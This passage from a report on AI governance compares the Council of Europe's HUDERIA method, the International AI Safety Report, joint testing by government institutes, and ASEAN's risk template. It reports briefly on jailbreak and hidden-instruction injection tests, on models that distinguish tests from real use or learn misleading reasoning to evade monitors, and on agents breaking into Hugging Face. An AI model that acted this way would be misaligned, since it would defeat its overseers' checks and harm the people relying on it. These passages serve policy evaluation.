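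Council of Europe staff then worked on the text, and governments negotiated it. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) aimed for "clear, concrete and objective criteria" to identify systems likely to pose significant risks. The version that delegates adopted on 28 November 2024 largely leaves the choice of criteria to the user. The organisation's Committee of Ministers approved that version in February 2025.

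The institute has stayed involved through David Leslie, the lead author of its 2021 proposal, who advised the new committee in April 2026 on three further parts of the method. The Council of Europe doesn't state in the published method who paid for the institute's work, and the committee's terms of reference cover travel but contain no budget for drafting.

### The treaty's article on risk

Article 16 requires each state that joins the treaty to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must consider a system's context and intended use, and the severity and probability of harm. They must include monitoring and documentation, and apply repeatedly during the system's life. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake, and require tests before first use and after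 significant changes. Each state must also assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights.

Article 16 covers most of the steps in ISO 31000 and would make them a legal duty. But the duty falls on states, which decide who must carry out an assessment, by what method and with what limits. An official could not assess a particular system using Article 16 alone.

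No state has to comply with the treaty yet. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and by late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

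The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the signatories are member states. One of them, Moldova, told the committee in April 2026 that it was trying to speed up ratification, as did Canada and Israel. After the last required ratification, there is a waiting period of at least three months, so even a fifth ratification in December 2026 would not bring the treaty into force before April 2027.

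### How HUDERIA grades harm

HUDERIA users grade each possible harm on four factors, which are almost the same as those in the OECD's due diligence guidance and UNESCO's impact assessment. The table, based on the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), shows what raises each grade.

| Variable | What raises the grade |
|---|---|
| Scale (seriousness) | Victims who would suffer more than others from the same event |
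| Scope (people affected and duration) | Large numbers, lasting effects, groups in which a high proportion of members are exposed |
| Reversibility | Harm that takes great effort to undo, or that nobody can undo |
| Probability | Evidence from data, experts or the setting that it will happen |

The first three make up severity, as in the OECD's guidance. HUDERIA has no fixed levels for any of the four, whereas UNESCO offers choices such as "serious" or "critical".

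### A ministry looks for welfare fraud

Suppose a ministry pays benefits to one million households, of which 10,000 claim fraudulently. It wants software that scores every claim once a year and flags the 20,000 most suspicious. The ministry plans to suspend those payments automatically until each household proves it is entitled to them. In trials, the software catches 6,000 of the 10,000 frauds, so the other 14,000 flagged households have done nothing wrong.

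The ministry's team begins the context-based risk analysis by describing the system, its data and the people it could affect. It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. The Council of Europe has published 34 questions for this, covering where an organisation will use the system, how developers built it and how staff will work with it. Five of the ministry's answers give cause for concern.

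| Question | The ministry's answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many people could the system affect? | A million households across the country | The scope is wide |
| Are they especially vulnerable? | Most are poor, and many have children | A missed payment does more damage |
| Does the system take decisions itself? | It suspends payments | Nobody catches a mistake before it does harm |
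| Do the data contain old patterns of discrimination? | Past investigators mostly targeted immigrants | The software may learn to do the same |
| How does the ministry measure performance? | By overall accuracy, which is 98.2% | The figure hides the false accusations |

The accuracy figure is correct. The software wrongly flags 14,000 households and misses 4,000 frauds, so it makes 18,000 errors in a million cases. But its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real frauds, is only 30%, which means seven out of ten households it flags are innocent. The Council of Europe recommends measures other than accuracy, including precision, for this reason.

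Next, the team maps the rights at stake. A list of sectors links public benefits to seven areas of concern, including privacy, equality, property and social security. Under social security, the Council of Europe mentions software that decides who is eligible or looks for incorrect payments, and warns that mistakes can have severe consequences for vulnerable people.

The analysis ends with triage, in which the team decides whether the system needs a full assessment, needs no further assessment, or should be abandoned. The method includes "zero questions" about whether AI is a sensible solution at all. The ministry should compare the software with alternatives such as matching claims against tax records or checking a random sample. If existing checks would find nearly as many frauds with fewer false accusations, it has a good reason to stop. In this example, the ministry concludes that the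 software finds frauds that other checks miss, and it proceeds to a full assessment because the possible harm is serious.

**Stakeholder engagement.** The team identifies whom to consult, considers its own blind spots, sets objectives, picks a method and holds the consultation. For example, analysts who have never claimed benefits might realise that they know little about living on them, and invite claimants, caseworkers and advice charities to a series of meetings. The participants might point out that people with irregular work report a different income every month, which the software treats as suspicious.

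This step is optional, although the ministry would probably not have found the problem by itself. The Council of Europe suggests choosing the level of consultation according to the risks found earlier.

**Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could happen, then regrades it using what it has learned. A cleaner with irregular hours loses her benefits for two months, falls behind with the rent and is at risk of eviction. The scale is high because she could lose her home. Reversibility is low because repaying the money later won't get the flat back. False accusations affect only 1.4% of all households, but the share among people with irregular work may be far higher, which raises the scope for that group. The harm is probable because the trials have already produced 14,000 such errors.

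The team also has to consider combined effects. If the housing agency used the same flag to reject applications, the cleaner could lose both her income and her chance of another flat because of one software error.

**Mitigation plan.** The Council of Europe ranks four kinds of response, from most to least preferred. The ministry might use all of them.

| Response | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
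| Avoid | It scraps automatic suspension and keeps paying while a caseworker checks the file |
| Mitigate | It removes changing income as a warning sign and compares error rates between groups |
| Restore | It repays wrongly withheld benefits within a week and clears the household's record |
| Compensate | It covers costs such as late-payment fees |

The plan should also specify who is responsible for each measure and how claimants can challenge a decision. The Council of Europe warns of "illusory" human oversight, in which a person nominally supervises the system but just accepts its output. A caseworker with three minutes per file would probably do that, so the ministry should record how often caseworkers overrule the software. The Congress of Local and Regional Authorities, the Council of Europe's assembly of local politicians, also wants "meaningful human oversight" of high-risk automated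 decisions, and gives social benefits as an example.

Under repeated review, the ministry assesses the system again as circumstances change. For example, if claimants start reporting their income weekly instead of monthly, software trained on monthly reports may flag thousands more claimants. The Council of Europe recommends a monitoring plan that lasts until the ministry retires the system, but leaves the ministry to choose the dates and triggers for reassessment. The ministry could repeat the assessment every year, and immediately if claimants win more than a tenth of their appeals.

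### Where the ministry has to use its judgement

If caseworkers correctly cleared nine out of ten innocent households, the other 1,400 would still lose their benefits each year. HUDERIA contains no limit to compare that number against, and no formula for combining the four variables. The Council of Europe suggests that users consider adopting a formula, a matrix or a set of rules, and leaves the choice to the authorities or the project team.

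That choice can determine the outcome. Suppose two ministries grade the remaining harm from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst, and both give it 4 for scale, 1 for scope, 4 for how hard it is to reverse and 2 for probability. The first ministry averages the three severity grades to get 3, then multiplies by the probability grade of 2 for a risk score of 6. The second uses the highest severity grade, 4, and gets 8. If both rejected anything scoring above 7, only the first would buy the software, although both had followed the method.

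The Council of Europe mentions that a formula may take account of grave harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many. This suggestion favours the second ministry's approach, because an average can hide grave harm to a few, but it doesn't require the first ministry to change its calculation.

The user also decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and may change the order of the steps or leave some out. In 2022 the staff aimed for objective criteria, but that aim has largely disappeared. Still, HUDERIA is a procedure, the fourth of the five kinds of output. It has users, a recommended order of steps and two grounds for rejecting a system, which are that its risks outweigh its benefits or that it is incompatible with human rights. HUDERIA is about as loose as NIST's framework.

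### The unfinished model

The method is short and leaves many practical questions open, so governments planned a more detailed HUDERIA Model to go with it. The first part, which ministers approved in February 2026, consists of the 34 questions and the lists of rights and sectors. The Council of Europe set deadlines for the rest, and the draft report of the committee's April meeting describes the progress on it by then.

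| Part of the model | Deadline | Progress by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on consulting stakeholders | End of 2026 | Committee asked for a revised draft |
| Roles and responsibilities | End of 2026 | Discussion paper |
| Guidelines for buying AI | End of 2027 | Discussion paper, working group planned |
| Report on compatibility with other frameworks | End of 2027 | Working group planned |
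| Templates and workflow | End of 2027 | Postponed |

The committee hoped to adopt the part on roles at its October 2026 meeting. Neither that part nor the guidance on consultation seems to be public in final form yet.

The templates come last, although officials who have never assessed an AI system would benefit most from a blank form and a completed example. The lists in the published part skip from C to E. The earlier committee had considered a list D but adopted the set without it.

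The Council of Europe says the published lists are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards, so a ministry could skip half of the 34 questions without falling below any official standard.

### Training exercises

The Council of Europe has tested HUDERIA mainly in training. About 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives attended the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*. Poland's data protection authority sent a representative (UODO's *HUDERIA Academy* (2025)).

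Participants spend two days applying the steps to a model case, which the organisation's staff develop with the Turing Institute. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Academy*, the case has to be relevant to the participants but too general to identify a particular country. The exercise can show whether people understand the questions, but not whether HUDERIA would have prevented harm, because no real claimant is affected.

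The organisation planned a version for local authorities in November 2026, partly to learn how to adapt the method for them (Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Local Authorities*). It is also preparing a health version with the OECD. Several of the groups that applied for observer status said they use HUDERIA or draw inspiration from it, but the committee's draft report doesn't describe any of their assessments.

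No results from a pilot on a real system appear to be public. The committee is supposed to set up an online platform for sharing experience with the method by the end of June 2027. Its instructions mention "successful use cases", and it would be unfortunate if this meant leaving out failures.

### A voluntary method beside a binding treaty

Critics can fairly object that the Council of Europe has not made its assessment method binding. The treaty will bind the states that ratify it but doesn't specify how a ministry should assess its software. HUDERIA does, but states may adapt it, use parts of it or choose something else.

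The Council of Europe presents HUDERIA on its training page as a way to "operationalise the principles" of the treaty, but writes in the published model that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing" the treaty. Governments probably wanted the disclaimer so that nobody could treat a departure from HUDERIA as a breach of the treaty.

There are good reasons for letting states choose. An EU country already has to follow the risk rules in the AI Act, and a second compulsory assessment might only produce more paperwork. Countries outside Europe can also use the method without joining the treaty. South Korea and Egypt told the committee in April 2026 that aligning national approaches with models such as HUDERIA was important.

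But flexibility helps careless governments as much as careful ones. A state could decide that a two-page checklist meets Article 16, and its critics would find no official standard in HUDERIA to hold it to. The treaty could at least have listed what an assessment must contain and required ministries to publish a summary.

### Private companies and national security

The treaty covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf, so a contractor running the fraud software for the ministry would fall under it. For other companies, states can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose.

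Governments' declarations so far differ on how the treaty will apply to private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's main chapters to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A Norwegian bank that used similar software to flag customers would therefore come under the treaty's obligations once the treaty took effect for Norway, while the rules for a Ukrainian bank would depend on what its government considered appropriate.

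States don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. If an intelligence service used the ministry's software to look for terrorists instead of fraudsters, Article 16 might not apply, even though a false accusation of terrorism could do far more damage than a suspended payment.

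HUDERIA has no such exemption. Its list of sectors includes police surveillance, detention and border control, so a security service could use it to assess its own systems. But HUDERIA is voluntary, the treaty doesn't require any method in this area, and the service would have little reason to show the result to anyone outside.

### General-purpose models

HUDERIA works best for a system with a known purpose. A ministry that uses software to detect benefit fraud, for example, can identify its claimants, estimate how many the software will wrongly accuse, and ask claimants what would happen if their payments stopped. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for every use, because the same model may be used to write school essays in one country and screen asylum claims in another.

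The 34 questions cover some dangers of more capable systems, including malicious use, high levels of autonomy and the repurposing of a system, including through "capability escalation". But none of them covers whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or act against its developer's instructions, and HUDERIA contains no tests or risk thresholds for such abilities. The treaty also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore have a very powerful model inside its laboratory for months before the treaty applied to it.

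Despite this limit, HUDERIA can still be a good method for ministries. The fraud software could push thousands of families into debt even if it is far from the frontier of AI. A hospital or ministry that builds a service on a general-purpose model could also use HUDERIA to assess that service, if the developer shares enough about how the model behaves. To assess the model itself, it would need evidence from people who test what such systems can do.

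## The International AI Safety Report and the network of government testing institutes

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have produced two expert bodies that study general-purpose AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which gives governments shared evidence by reviewing research on what the most capable models can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. The other is a network of ten government institutes and offices that test models together and are working towards shared measurement. Neither body has produced a rule for what a company or government must do when a model performs badly in a test.

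### Who writes the safety report

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a common evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to the sustainable development institute IISD. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

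The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing team of over 30 people with full discretion over the text. Senior academics, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, comment on drafts. The companies can therefore dispute what the team writes about their industry, but they can't block it.

Governments have a similar role. For the second edition, 29 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback on the report. According to the UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, members also promote the findings in their own countries. In the UN's scientific panel, by contrast, the people governments appoint are the authors.

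The secretariat has 14 people, nine at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. This makes the report easier to run than a BRICS study group that changes hosts every year, but the report depends heavily on one government staying interested.

Like the UN panel, the writers make no specific policy recommendations.

### Which governments backed it

Bengio and colleagues state that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. In practice, supporting it means little more than nominating a panel member, which Britain, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Germany, Kenya and 22 other countries did for the 2026 edition.

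American officials commented on drafts of the report, but the United States declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce. It is unclear whether the officials objected to the content or wanted fewer international commitments. The report was published anyway, but without the support of the government best placed to demand information from the leading developers, most of which are American.

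Russia, South Africa and Iran have no member on the panel. The British government drew the panel from the 30 countries it had invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, so the panel's membership still largely matches that list.

### Three categories of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks into three categories.

| Category | Risks | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
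| Malfunctions | Unreliable output, loss of control | Models now more often distinguish a test from real use |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of the labour market, weaker human autonomy | Demand for early-career workers shows signs of falling in some exposed jobs, such as writing |

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. A hospital safety officer worried that a system ranks elderly patients too low would therefore find less on that subject in the newer edition.

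The categories could also confuse lawyers and officials, because the report and the EU's AI Act use "systemic risk" differently. In the report, a systemic risk results from the widespread use of AI across society. Under the Act, the term refers to large-scale harm from certain general-purpose models, which could include help with a biological weapon.

### What the report found about risk management

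Developers now work out how someone could misuse a model, test it for dangerous abilities and collect incident reports, all of which belong in a risk framework. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues call these the most detailed voluntary frameworks now in use, but found that they differ substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. The EU, South Korea and California have begun to turn some practices into law, but it is too early to judge the results.

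Every safeguard the team reviewed has a weakness. Developers can remove dangerous material from training data, but they miss some of it. People can supervise a system's decisions, but they tend to trust its output too readily. Software can monitor the reasoning a model writes down, but the model can learn to mislead if developers train it to write harmless-looking reasoning. The team concludes that developers may need to combine several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses.

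The gaps in the evidence are more serious for anyone trying to write a procedure. Researchers lack good measures of how severe and common the emerging risks are. They also know little about how well safeguards work in ordinary use, or how far companies keep their voluntary commitments. Even careful testing before release may not help much, because the results don't reliably predict what a model will do afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap".

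The International AI Safety Report assesses the evidence, as the governments at Bletchley Park requested. It covers research published before December 2025, so it is already dated in a fast-moving field. It states that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the UN panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had all been present.

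India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that global risk management frameworks are "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. The network of government testing institutes is responsible for supplying better measurements.

### The network of institutes

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their technical institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. At the launch, the network announced a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according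 to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). MLex reported the change under the title *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

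American politics probably contributed too. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made it easier for the United States to remain a member.

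Britain coordinates the network in 2026. The members are now working to agree on how to test advanced AI and to write guidance for independent testers. They have run three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the three tests | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability |
| Multilingual safety, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language |
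| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 9 for fraud and data leaks | 156 per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama model the same easy maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples first, and two of them used the same eight. The Singaporean institute still scored the model at 89.9% and the American institute at 96.4%.

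The three teams shared their code and read through the transcripts to find out why. They had set different limits on answer length, and their software extracted the final answer differently. After they corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while Britain's was 94.8% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

On a reading test, the model scored 73.3% when Britain's team ran it, 77.5% for Singapore's and 82.7% for the United States'. This time the teams had deliberately used different instructions. The American team had spent longer improving theirs and had asked the model to reason step by step. None of the teams had made a mistake, but each score partly reflected how much work the team had put into its instructions.

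The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the examples of reasoning were in English. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that members translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Many tried to get help with violent crime, non-violent crime, invasions of privacy or theft of intellectual property. Others were jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules. A third model graded the answers, and then people did.

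The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model did better, so a hospital couldn't use the result to choose between them. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking attempts acceptably. However, both models protected privacy worse in English than in some other languages.

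The exercise, meant to improve the method, uncovered two problems with comparing countries. The first was translation. The Canadian team graded Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer made sense. For example, a request to use T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright protection, because the Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

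The second was grading, where the AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given harmful information after a warning, and the AI grader had passed the answer because of the warning. An institute that used only an AI grader to save money could therefore rate a model as safer than an institute with human graders would. The results also come from one run per language, and most languages had few graders.

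*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a November 2026 study of evaluation projects in Africa, considers the methods rigorous but calls the exercise "extractive collaboration". It reports that Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The criticism is fair, since a country that only grades answers can't check a result it doubts. Kenya had more influence on the next exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking results.

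### Testing agents

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the other nine members published the third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. In that exercise, they tested AI agents with access to tools.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks. In the first, the request was openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In the third, the user left out something the agent needed to know, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message. The tools were simulated.

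One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, compared with best results of around 99% in the earlier exercise. An agent failed a task if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools, so the scores don't show that the agents did harm in most of the tasks. In English, the agents were unable to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks.

An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. Canadian testers found that both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out Farsi instructions. The testers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents improve. The French team concluded that a single pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret and that testers should report each kind of task separately.

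The two AI graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. People also disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent acts unsafely when it sends a doctor someone's personal data without removing the name, even though many hospitals would want the name included.

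In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The success rate depended most on which collection the tasks came from. Doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped. Making the output more random reduced one model's success and barely affected the other's. Seah and colleagues are inconsistent about which model was more sensitive, naming one in their results and the other in their conclusions.

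On one of the two task collections, faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but a tester who didn't read the transcripts might have reported that a model couldn't hack when the test was partly broken.

### The first shared guidance

On 24 July 2026, the network's members published guidance based on some of these lessons, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance is for independent testers who assess models for governments and companies. Under NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), testers first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they want to measure. They then choose an existing test, plan the procedure, find out how to get the model's best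 performance, write the code, run it and look for errors.

Members reached a sensible compromise on comparability. Testers should always grade answers by the same criteria, but they may use different prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. They should use identical prompts when comparing how models respond to a particular prompt. They should also check an automatic grader against human judgement on a sample of answers.

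The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. NAAIMES excludes tests of safeguards, of agents, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These are the subjects of the second and third exercises, so the members' most ambitious joint work still has no common procedure. The members plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

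NAAIMES also excludes the interpretation of results. The guidance names its user and gives ordered steps, so it is much more practical than a statement of principles. But the steps end at a score, and the guidance has no risk threshold or other criteria for deciding what to do about that score. In ISO 31000's terms, it helps users analyse a risk but not evaluate or treat it, so it isn't a complete risk framework.

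The network's members had not agreed on whether a test needs to start from a risk. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in early 2026, lists this as an open question, along with how flexible a template for test reports should be. Some testers first write down how the ability they measure could lead to harm, while others measure general abilities, such as mathematics, without any particular harm in mind.

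### Evidence, measurement and a rule

The hospital's system for ranking emergency patients shows what is missing. The table uses the same invented figures as before.

| What governments share | In the hospital's case | For the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Studies found one dangerous error in every 500 to 5,000 rankings | The International AI Safety Report |
| Measurement | Two laboratories test the same system and both find one error in 1,000 | The joint exercises, and the 2026 guidance for automated tests |
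| A rule | Every hospital switches off a system that makes more than one error in 4,000 | Nothing from either body |

The safety officer can learn from evidence that ranking systems can be dangerous, but she needs a reliable measurement to know how dangerous hers is. Another hospital could get the same figure and keep the system running, so a rule is needed to set what both hospitals must do.

A rule based on test scores also depends on how those scores are measured. If governments had required further checks on any model that solved more than 92% of the pilot's maths problems, the same Llama model would have needed them in the United States but not in Singapore, based on the first results. The institutes therefore have good reason to work on measurement before anyone sets limits.

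They don't have to finish it first, however, because a rule can allow for imprecise tests, for example by requiring a second institute to repeat any test whose result falls within five points of the limit. Waiting for perfect agreement also leaves companies to choose their own limits in the meantime.

UK AISI reports that France's institute advises testers with limited resources to work out in advance which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change what happens next. This is a useful first step because a tester who writes down those answers has something close to a threshold. If several governments wrote down the same answers, they would have a shared threshold.

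The institutes could fairly reply that they are technical offices and shouldn't set risk limits. The next summit was the obvious place for governments to set those limits.

### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. The second safety report had come out earlier that month, in time for participants to use it, and the network had planned to meet at the summit. The declaration that governments endorsed mentions neither the report nor the network. It takes note of an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, a separate initiative to pool research capacity.

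The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". In the closest passage, two paragraphs headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the summit recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks. It also recognises a voluntary Trusted AI Commons, a platform of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. The platform might eventually include tests useful to a safety officer, but the declaration doesn't require anyone to run them.

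Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the summit's declaration. Analysts had expected this because the summit covered so many subjects and earlier summits had ended in vague promises. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the text as voluntary and non-binding, but the lack of concrete commitments is a bigger weakness than its legal status.

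The number of signatures was more impressive. An Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, while other counts range from 88 to 91. The embassy's list includes China, Russia and the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. It also includes every BRICS member except South Africa, whose president called for mandatory incident reporting that September.

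Governments reached such wide agreement by leaving out almost everything that could have led to a rule. In 2024, a much smaller group of 27 countries had at least agreed to look for risk thresholds, but the New Delhi text doesn't include that goal. The wide agreement may still be worth having if it keeps rival governments talking.

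## ASEAN's guide and its risk assessment template

In 2024, ASEAN's ten members agreed on a guide to AI that contains a form for assessing risk, which makes it more practical than the New Delhi declaration. They did so even though ASEAN decides by consensus, as BRICS does, and its members included an absolute monarchy (Brunei), two communist one-party states (Vietnam and Laos) and several democracies. BRICS still has no common framework.

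### Singapore's draft

ASEAN endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. The guide is for organisations that develop or use "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend. ASEAN (2024) describes the guide as the joint work of all its member states. Singapore led the development, according to ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*.

Singapore also supplied much of the content, so the other nine governments had a working text to amend. Singapore had published the second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2020, along with a self-assessment guide for companies. The regional guide has the same four main parts as Singapore's framework, and ASEAN acknowledges that it adapted the risk template from the self-assessment guide. The drafters also consulted UNESCO's Recommendation and the EU's ethics guidelines.

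In October 2023, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that a confidential draft of ASEAN's guide had gone to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for feedback. The companies' comments do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the feedback weakened the guide. ASEAN wants its own bodies to review the guide periodically "in consultation with industry partners", and doesn't mention patients, workers or consumer groups in that plan.

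### The 39 questions

The template is an annex to the guide. Developers, organisations that use AI and their internal ethics committees can all fill it in. The table gives a shortened question from each part.

| Part | Number of questions | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 4 | Do the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs? |
| Internal governance | 4 | Do senior managers support and take part in AI governance? |
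| Human involvement | 4 | How probable and how severe is the harm? |
| Operations | 23 | Does the dataset represent the setting where the system will work? |
| Communication | 4 | Can users opt out? |

Each question has a column of suggested practices and an empty column for the response. About two-thirds of the operations questions concern data. The data questions would help a hospital that wants to buy a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. ASEAN suggests comparing a dataset with population statistics, which could show that it contains too few elderly patients. But for three questions, including whether the dataset is relevant, the only suggestion is "N.A."

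A hospital that buys its system from another company can't answer many of the template's questions alone. ASEAN advises buyers to use the contract to require the seller to provide information about the data, how the developer built the model, and its safeguards. A buyer of a ready-made product may not be able to get all of this information. It should then consider how much the missing information matters and whether it can still use the product.

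### From harm to human involvement

The template's most useful part links the risk of harm to how much control people should have. Users rate the severity of harm, then its probability, as high or low. They can consider effects on lives and livelihoods, effects on privacy, and how reversible the damage is. They then choose one of three levels of human involvement.

| Level | Who decides | ASEAN's example |
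|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person, with AI giving only advice | A doctor diagnosing a patient with the help of an AI prediction |
| Human-over-the-loop | The AI system, while a person watches and can step in | A driver ready to take the wheel of a self-driving car |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI system, with no human override | Software recommending products to shoppers |

ASEAN generally recommends the first level when severity and probability are both high. If both are low, the system can run with minimal human intervention. The hospital might fill in the line on human involvement as follows, using the same invented figures.

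| Question | Suggested practice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 What is the appropriate level of human involvement? | Choose one of the three levels, considering severity and probability | Human-in-the-loop. Severity is high because a patient ranked too low could die. Probability is high because we expect 20 dangerous errors a year. A nurse decides every patient's place in the queue and treats the ranking as advice. |

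The hospital had planned for nurses to recheck only the patients the system ranked low, which is closer to supervision. Under this answer, a nurse would have to decide on all 20,000 patients a year. That would take more staff time, but she could also notice when the system had ranked a patient with a sprained ankle above someone with chest pain.

Like the Council of Europe, ASEAN warns that staff may approve a system's output out of habit. The template has no question on how to detect this, so the hospital would have to add its own check. For example, it could put a few deliberately wrong rankings in a training session and count how many the nurses catch.

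ASEAN's definitions of high and minimal risk leave no room for the "medium risk" level it also describes. High-risk systems are those with high severity, high probability or both, and minimal-risk systems are those where both are low, which covers every combination. Taken literally, the definitions would also make a shop's recommendation software high-risk if it often suggested the wrong shoes, because the probability of a trivial harm is high. Yet ASEAN uses recommendation software as its example of a system that needs no human control. Most users would probably see that the harm is trivial, but they would have to ignore the definitions to rate the risk as minimal.

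ASEAN's guide also lets users consider whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed financial trading, for example, nobody can approve each order. For safety-critical systems, the template includes a question on whether staff can take control or the system can shut itself down safely.

### What the template leaves open

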